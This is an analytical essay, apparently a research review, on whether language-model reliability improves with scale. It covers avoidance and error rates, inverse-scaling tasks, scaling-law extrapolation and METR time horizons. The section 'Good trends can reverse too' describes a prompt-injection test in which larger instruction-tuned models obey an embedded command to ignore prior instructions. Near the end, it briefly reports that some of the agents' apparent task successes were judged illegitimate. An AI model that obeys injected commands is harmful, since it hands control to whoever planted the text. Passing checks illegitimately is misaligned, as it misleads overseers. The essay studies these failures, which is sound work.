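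Zhang and colleagues say that a single run would have ranked the erratic models among the best, but this is true only if that run happened to succeed. With Gemini, two runs in three would have produced nothing. Three runs are also too few to estimate a failure rate. One failed run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and the 60 questions in each run don't narrow that range, because a refusal affects all of them at once.

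The study is more useful for showing where failures come from. Some failures, such as those caused by a time limit or a website that didn't open a Word document, had nothing to do with the model's ability, so replacing the model wouldn't fix them. A hospital or university therefore needs to test the product it will use, because results from a different interface may not apply to it.

### Wrong answers and refusals since o3

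In April 2025, the trend that Zhou and colleagues described seemed to be continuing in reasoning models. OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. This closely resembles the older GPT models' shift from avoiding questions to attempting nearly all of them.

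Later models show different trends. Kalai and colleagues published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that let us compare how often models declined to answer and how often they were wrong when they answered.

| Model | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3% | 79% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 28% |

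All four later models were wrong less often than o4-mini when they answered, though small models like o4-mini know fewer facts. Of the four, only Claude declined a large share of questions. OpenAI can also train a model to decline questions, as it did with GPT-5-mini. Making models more capable therefore did not have to eliminate avoidance.

More avoidance doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined, yet it gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.5 (28% of all questions against 30%) and almost twice as many right ones. For someone who believes every answer, Gemini is a better choice than Claude on these questions, however harmful a wrong answer is. GPT-5 got 12 more questions in 100 right than Claude and 14 more wrong, so Claude is the better of those two if a wrong answer does more than about 0.86 times as much harm as a right one does good.

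SimpleQA tests models on obscure facts without web search, so these rates are much higher than people should expect on everyday questions. The table shows that the trend can change direction, but all its models date from 2025, so it doesn't show which direction most developers have taken since.

### Which of the 2024 findings still hold?

The later studies used different tasks and often different measures, so none directly repeats the 2024 study. The comparison is clearest for avoidance and for errors on easy tasks.

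| Finding in 2024 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers replaced avoidance | o3 fits the pattern. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro still rarely decline, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini often do | Reversed in some models |
| Models had almost no range of easy tasks free of errors | o1 made no errors on ten of fifteen cleaned benchmarks, and larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones | Weakened |
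| Newer models were less sensitive to wording, but still sensitive | GPT-5 is much steadier than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Several agents still lose accuracy on GAIA when the task is reworded | Persists |
| Models gave little sign of which answers were wrong | Calibration is better, but discrimination has barely improved on GAIA | Mostly persists |

None of these later studies repeated the 2024 test of whether people notice a model's mistakes. Such a test matters more as errors become rarer, because people who see a model succeed almost every time have less reason to check it. If users catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, the number they miss will fall more slowly than the error rate, and could even rise.

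## Have bad trends reversed in larger models?

Some tasks on which language models did worse as they grew have since become easy for larger or newer models. On other tasks, performance recovered only slightly, and on at least one it improved with size before getting worse. The clearest evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which bigger models do worse. After the organisers identified these trends, other researchers ran the same tasks on a larger model family to see whether the trends continued.

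### Eleven tasks on which size hurt

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the contest's 99 submissions and 11 winning tasks. All 11 won third prizes, and the judges awarded no second or grand prize, partly because many entrants had not shown that failing their task would matter much in practice. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tested them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, the largest with 280 billion parameters. Hired workers agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the questions they checked from each winning task, so people find these tasks easy.

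One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, describes someone who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, took the bet and won. The model must say whether taking the bet was the right decision. It wasn't, because the bet loses money on average. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can match all ten answers by looking only at the outcome. Small models did about as well as guessing, but larger ones learned to judge by the outcome and did worse.

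Another winner, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. For example, the model must choose "dog" or "pigeon" to complete "A beagle is not a type of". Small models were right about half the time, while many larger ones tended to choose the wrong answer, "dog". In Memo Trap, the model must give a familiar saying a new ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

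### What happened in a larger family

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which have 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on all eleven tasks. The largest had almost twice as many parameters as any model in the contest and about five times the training computation, roughly one year's growth at the rate Epoch AI reports for leading models. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks (called U-shaped scaling), kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

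| Task | What the model must do | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then recovered strongly | 100% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then recovered strongly | No result |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the valid argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Fell, then partly recovered | Near-perfect |
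| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Fell, then partly recovered | No result |
| Memo Trap | Give a familiar saying a new ending | Fell, then partly recovered | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Fell, then partly recovered | No result |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation instead of copying the last answer | Rose | Near-perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help explain an event | Fell | Good |
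| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning, such as π = 462 | Fell | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Fell | No result |

The count of six overstates the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on the four tasks with a partial recovery, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap it also did worse than chance. If a reversal means that the largest model clearly beats the smallest, the trend reversed for PaLM on at most three of the eleven tasks, including Repetitive Algebra.

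Each of these curves is also based on only four models. The smallest used less than 1% of the training computation of the next one up, and the upturn depends on the last point or two. On Repetitive Algebra, PaLM improved across its whole range, including sizes at which GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher models got worse, so some difference other than size, perhaps in training data, must explain at least part of the gap between the families.

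### Why a trend might turn round

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task" whose answer is wrong for the real one. In the beagle question, the distractor is to say what a beagle is, and the real task also requires accounting for the "not". A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A mid-sized model can do the distractor and confidently answers "dog". A large model can do the real task and answers "pigeon".

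A formula shows how this produces a U-shaped trend. Suppose a model does the real task with probability t. When it doesn't, it gives the distractor's wrong answer with probability d and otherwise guesses between two answers. Its accuracy is then t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2. In an invented example, a small model with t and d both at zero gets 50%, a mid-sized model with t at 10% and d at 80% gets 19%, and a large model with t at 90% and d at 95% gets 90%. Accuracy dips because d rises before t does. A forecaster can infer almost nothing from the drop to 19% about whether or when t will rise.

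The small model scores higher in this example because it guesses, so the decline doesn't mean that the mid-sized model lacks a skill the small one had. The mid-sized model is less accurate but easier to predict, since someone who knew about the problem with "not" could expect a wrong answer nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues think it fits tasks with a distractor or misleading examples, but they are less sure about tasks such as Memo Trap, in which the instructions conflict with memorised text. A larger model may follow the instructions better but also remember the text better, and either effect could be stronger. The effect of memory was stronger in GPT-4, which was less accurate on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

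### Good trends can reverse too

Prompt Injection showed the opposite trend. In this task, the model is instructed to copy or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions they contain. The first few sentences are ordinary, but the next is an instruction to ignore its previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The correct response is to copy that sentence like the others.

The smallest models couldn't copy the text. Performance improved until training computation reached about 10²¹ operations, then got worse in every model family as larger models began to obey the embedded command. Someone who had tested only models below that level would have extrapolated the improvement and missed a security vulnerability in larger ones. The worst performers at large sizes were among those post-trained to follow instructions. The organisers scored this task by the probability a model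 gave to the right continuation, so part of the decline may reflect growing confidence in a wrong one rather than more frequent failures.

A trend can also reverse more than once. When McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic's largest model through training, its performance on the Resisting Correction task fell, rose and then fell again.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) reports the result closest to the worry about easy tasks. Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty and found U-shaped scaling on the hard ones. On the easy ones, performance rose, fell and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to recover. Researchers who tested only models from the middle of that range would have seen performance fall on easy questions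 and rise on hard ones. They might well have concluded that scaling was making models less dependable, which would have been wrong for larger models. Even a trend that fits every existing model can reverse in slightly larger ones.

### How newer models do on these tasks

GPT-4 did well on four of the six tasks for which McKenzie and colleagues give results, including Into the Unknown, on which PaLM was still getting worse at 540 billion parameters. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Developers of later models could also have trained on the prize's tasks, since the organisers published them.

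By 2025, several of the tasks had become too easy to be informative. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the eleven tasks. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were near-perfect. But Claude's accuracy on Memo Trap dropped when it used extended reasoning. The tests varied how long each model reasoned, not its size, so they don't show whether the earlier failures disappeared because models got larger.

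The weakness behind Memo Trap still appears in recent models on a different task. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The more thoroughly models had memorised a riddle, the worse they tended to do on its altered version.

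Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops in performance from real to altered riddles, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest, so this kind of failure can shrink a great deal between two releases from one company. The researchers didn't enable extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation. Models might do better with time to work through the question.

### Lost ability or bad habit?

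A larger model can score worse on a task because it lacks the ability to do it, or because it doesn't use that ability by default. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing only the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the scaling trends on all four tasks where PaLM's scores had fallen with size became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed its reasoning step by step, models of every size got nearly 100% on Modus Tollens. The largest models could therefore do that task, even though their ordinary responses didn't show it.

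*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) got a similar result by asking models to write less instead of more. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion on 115 of the problems (7.7%), while the large models did better on 715. Hakim suspected that large models were getting easy problems wrong by elaborating too much, and re-ran the 115 problems on three small and four large models with limits on response length.

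| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only, no working | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

Asking for brief answers removed two-thirds of the gap, almost entirely by improving the large models. The large models moved ahead by 7.7 points on the problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics set, and by 15.9 points on those from MMLU-STEM, a science set. These two reversals are based on at most 13 and 11 problems, respectively.

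Hakim concludes that large models have superior abilities that don't show under ordinary prompts. That may be right, but the experiment changed more than length. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained only the question, while the brief one also told the model to give the letter of its answer. Hakim's software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear answer, so some of the gain may have come from tidier formatting. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, is a useful check because its ordinary prompt already specified the format. The gap on BoolQ did not shrink (it was 23.5 points with the ordinary prompt and 24.3 with the brief one). Hakim attributes this to BoolQ requiring models to combine information from several sentences, which takes some elaboration.

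Hakim also chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures will have been flukes of the prompt's wording, so almost any rewording would have removed a few. A fairer test would include a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also below Hakim's own threshold for "large". Hakim picked models partly because they seemed especially prone to the problem, and describes the two-thirds reduction as an upper bound.

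A larger study of models that answer questions about images found a weaker effect from prompting. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) identified 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family on some category of question. When they asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, but in 96 cases it kept a lead of at least five. The gap narrowed partly because the smaller model became less accurate, which happened in 251 of the 375 cases.

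Much of the evidence therefore points to response habits that developers could change through training, without a new architecture. That does little to help someone using the model as it is. Wei and colleagues note that most people don't include solved examples in their prompts. The two remedies also conflict, since one is to have the model write more and the other is to have it write less. A user who doesn't know which kind of question they have can't choose between them, and so can't depend on an ability that appears only under the right prompt.

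### How much does the precedent prove?

The seven upturns among the prize's eleven tasks don't imply a 64% chance that another bad trend will reverse, because the judges selected tasks for getting worse. To win, a task had to show a roughly steady decline on some public and some private models. Testing on private models guarded against flukes in one model family, but any group of trends picked at their worst is likely to include some that later improve. Many of the tasks also contained a tempting wrong answer by design, and the distractor explanation predicts a recovery on such tasks.

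Saxena and colleagues give a better idea of how common reversals are, because they used standard benchmarks instead of tasks designed to cause trouble. They made 10,434 comparisons among 19 models in four families, and the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions in 3.6% of them. When they compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the figure fell to 1.4% (9 of 666). Of the curves where a smaller model led by that much at least once, 87% went both up and down instead of declining steadily.

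Some rises and falls in accuracy are probably noise. On one category of engineering questions, accuracy across the eight InternVL models, from smallest to largest, was 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28%. Testing only the second, third and fourth models would have shown a steady decline. But the exact percentages are all consistent with a set of only 29 questions, so a few different answers would change the shape of the curve.

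However, these results concern accuracy, which can recover while reliability does not. Two older trends are more relevant to reliability. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that larger models' results varied more with the format of the prompt. Later tests mostly show the opposite, although they measured sensitivity differently. For example, GPT-5's results varied far less with rewording than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a finding that larger models were more likely to repeat common misconceptions. In later tests of larger models, truthfulness began to improve with size, and in others, post-training reversed the trend.

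The rise in wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 can continue only while models still avoid some questions. In the earlier comparison of invented models, wrong answers rose from 20 in 100 for model A to 35 for model B. If a larger successor to B answers every question and gets 80 right, its wrong answers fall back to 20, and the trend reverses even though the model has learned nothing about when to decline.

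No such arithmetic guarantees that a model will get better at recognising its own errors. Developers had an incentive to fix Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens, because correct answers on those tasks earn credit on any test. Most popular benchmarks still give no credit for an honest "I don't know", so the incentive that helped reverse the trends on the prize's tasks is largely missing for recognising errors, which matters most for reliability.

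## Can a fitted curve predict reliability at much larger scale?

Researchers can predict a large language model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, quite accurately from much smaller models. Success on particular tasks is harder to predict, and the rate of rare failures is harder still. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to chart success as models improve, but researchers can learn little from its data about 99% reliability, even in existing models.

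### Why training loss is predictable

For each token, the loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if q was 50%, and 4.6 if q was 1%. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss usually falls along a power law as models grow:

L(x) = E + a/xᵇ

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, because no model can predict exactly what a writer will say next. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in x reduces the loss above E by about 11%.

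Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest a reason for this regularity in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and that models learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/kᵇ⁺¹, the loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/nᵇ. A model might learn each skill suddenly, but the loss averaged over all of them would still fall smoothly. On this account, a forecaster could predict the loss almost perfectly without being able to predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as addition.

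Loss also barely reflects rare mistakes. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99% once in every 100,000 tokens, its average loss rises by about 0.00005. That is too little to notice on a chart, but a single such token could ruin a long piece of work.

### Scores that jump and curves that bend

Task scores often have a built-in threshold. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The score seems to rise suddenly even though accuracy per token improves steadily.

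Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain many reports of abilities that appear suddenly in large models. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps turned into gradual gains. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate the smoother measure and convert the result back. But partial credit doesn't help a user who needs the exact total, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects p to be 99% and it turns out to be 98%, a 100-token answer will be right 13% of the time instead of the predicted 37%.

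Multiple-choice scores add a further complication because they also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but raise the probability of a plausible wrong answer from 8% to 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now chooses the wrong one.

Some predictions have nevertheless worked well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI also sorted programming problems by difficulty and predicted how often GPT-4 would solve them, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is a single result from one model, but Zhou and colleagues later criticized the same kind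 of error, and it occurred on the problems where a forecaster would have expected the least trouble.

A curve can also bend beyond the measured range. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a formula that joins several power laws. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where y is the error, d is the scale at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the error above a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and if that sum is negative the error rises again. Such a curve can describe the U-shaped trends on some of the Inverse Scaling Prize's tasks.

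Caballero and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated better than simpler ones on many tasks, but it can't predict a sharp break from data that end far before the break. When x is much smaller than d, the term in square brackets is almost exactly 1, so the data contain practically no information about d or c₁. For example, suppose an error rate halves with every tenfold increase in scale, from 20% to 10% to 5%. These three measurements fit a curve that keeps falling at the same rate and one that flattens after the next tenfold increase equally well. After scale grows by another factor of 10,000, the first curve gives an error rate of 0.3% and the second gives 2.5%, which is eight times as high.

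*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results on 46 tasks and found that scores closely followed a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss, on only 39% of them. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Seemingly harmless choices, such as which text researchers use to measure loss, could change the trend altogether. A more flexible curve might predict some of the irregular tasks, so these results don't mean that extrapolation fails 61% of the time. Some of the tasks that have followed a straight line so far may also stop doing so at larger scales.

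### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR avoids some of these problems by combining many tasks into a single measure, the time horizon. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found, using an early set of tasks, that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To calculate it, METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

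p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is one-quarter, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/12, which makes β about 0.56. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is about 11 seconds. If the 80% horizon is 2 hours instead, β is about 0.77 and the 99% horizon is about 1.9 minutes.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
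|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 hour | 14 minutes | 11 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 6 seconds |

If the 50% horizon stays fixed, doubling the 80% horizon multiplies the 99% horizon by about ten. This is because the formula raises any change in the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to the power ln 99/ln 4, or about 3.3, and 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10.

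METR's real estimates are at least this uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's risk report of May 2026, which put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). The central figures imply a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the ends of the 80% range imply 99% horizons of 6 seconds and 5 minutes, but the 50% horizon is also uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours.

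### What changes when the analysis changes

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on its methods. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20%. For the new analysis, METR tried a range of other reasonable choices, which had the largest effects on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it had measured at the time.

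Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Such failures are extremely unlikely under the formula, so fitting them required a shallower curve, which raised the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

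The table applies METR's formula to some of these results. The 99% horizons are calculated from the other two figures and are not METR's own estimates.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 51 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
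| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | 3.7 minutes |

Across methods, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of 1.7 and the 99% horizon by a factor of 12. The method with the longest 50% horizon also gives the shortest 99% horizon. Someone relying on the headline 50% figure could therefore badly misjudge whether a model is dependable on short tasks.

All four rows use the same type of curve, but the choice of curve also adds uncertainty. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which Hamilton had used to study agents' failure rates, and a version of its usual curve in which even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. Both predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard method. When all three curves are drawn through the same 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of 1 hour, the two alternatives give a 99% horizon of about 4 seconds,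 compared with 11 seconds for the standard curve. The version with the built-in failure rate has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 99.5%. A Cauchy curve, which METR included because it allows for many more failures on easy tasks, puts the 99% horizon at far less than a trillionth of a second.

### Does the trend at 50% carry over to 99%?

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to flawed tasks and choices of method. But METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar.

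In METR's formula, this means expecting β to stay the same. If it does, every p-horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and all of them double in the same amount of time. There is some support for this, because METR's curves predicted unseen results better when all models shared one value of β than when each had its own. This could mean that β is much the same for every model, or only that METR has too few tasks to measure the differences.

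If β is constant, even a tenfold uncertainty in the 99% horizon has only a modest effect on a forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as a recent estimate suggests, a 99% horizon of 11 seconds would reach one hour in about two and a half years, and one of 1.9 minutes would reach it in about a year and a half. The 50% horizon would by then be about 3,800 hours in the first case, nearly two years of full-time work, and about 380 hours in the second. Measuring either 50% horizon directly would require tasks far longer than any in METR's published set, where no task exceeds 30 hours.

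A modest change in β would make the forecast wrong. Suppose the model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours has a successor with horizons of 96 hours and 8 hours. The 50% horizon has grown eightfold and the 80% horizon fourfold, but β has fallen from 0.77 to 0.56 and the 99% horizon from 1.9 minutes to 1.5. The successor is slightly less reliable on very short tasks, even though the 50% and 80% trends show rapid progress.

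Training could also remove failures on easy tasks, which would make the curve steeper and the 99% horizon grow faster than the 50% horizon. METR's experiment with tasks under 15 minutes gives an idea of the effect. Developers have good reason to remove these failures because customers notice them, so METR's expectation could be too pessimistic.

### How good are the tasks?

METR's results depend more on its choice of tasks than on its choice of curve. The January 2026 version of its test, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new set lowered one GPT-4 model's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Over three years, doubling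 every 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 330.

The human times are also imprecise. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those listed as longest.

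The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

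A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may add more difficulty for a model at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch scored better than METR's on all twelve of the paper's tests on unseen tasks, although some of the differences were small.

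The flat stretch matters for high reliability because the implied 99% horizons of recent models lie just below it or at its lower end. If the pattern holds at high success rates, a model may need only a little more ability to extend its 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond the longest existing tasks. It could flatten again or rise much more steeply, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

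A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore closer to the steady customer-service agent than the erratic one, but that consistency is useful only to someone who knows which tasks belong to which third. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent.

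The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which METR acknowledges makes them cleaner than most paid work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. The automatic checks need supervision too. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

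### Forecasts against results

The trend had an informal test in January 2026, when the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She chose 24 hours to allow for the recent acceleration, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

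METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The long-run trend was therefore too low by a factor of two after less than a year. The horizon kept growing exponentially, as the trend predicted, but the growth sped up. The comparison is rough, because METR added much longer tasks to the set and most of the human times for them are again estimates.

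Models did worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few judgement tasks to fit a trend to them yet.

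Investor and author Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their models' performance on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

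The forecast horizons in his comparison are converted from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rather than measured by METR, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Part could also come from vague or impossible requests in real work, which no model could complete. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and it is far larger than the differences between METR's alternative curves. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model at work, the kind of task therefore matters more than the details of the fit.

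### What a perfect score proves

Testers can also measure a failure rate directly, without fitting a curve. If a model fails each trial with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

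It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a model is at least 99% reliable, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, to about 470 for 99%. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A model that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of about 9% on similar tasks.

Running those 31 tasks ten times each would not provide 310 independent trials, because repeated runs of a task usually all have the same outcome. To support a claim about new tasks, testers need 300 different tasks, and for a 99% horizon they would need about that many at each length of interest. A single length would therefore require more tasks than METR's entire January set contains.

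The tasks must also be almost free of mistakes. If 1% of them are impossible or have the wrong answer key, a perfect model has a 95% chance of failing at least one task in a sample of 300. If 2% are broken, no model can score above 98% on average, and the measured 99% horizon will be zero for every model. Testers can inspect each failure and discard the broken tasks, as Vendrow and colleagues did with older benchmarks, but this takes expert time and is much harder when each task represents a week's work.

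The 3/n rule applies only to the tested model, on tasks drawn from the same source, so it provides no bound for a model ten times as large. A developer could repeat the test on each new model, which takes many trials but requires no assumption about the shape of a curve. Extrapolation replaces those trials with such an assumption, which is hardest to check at the success rates that take the most trials to measure.

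### Predicting success task by task

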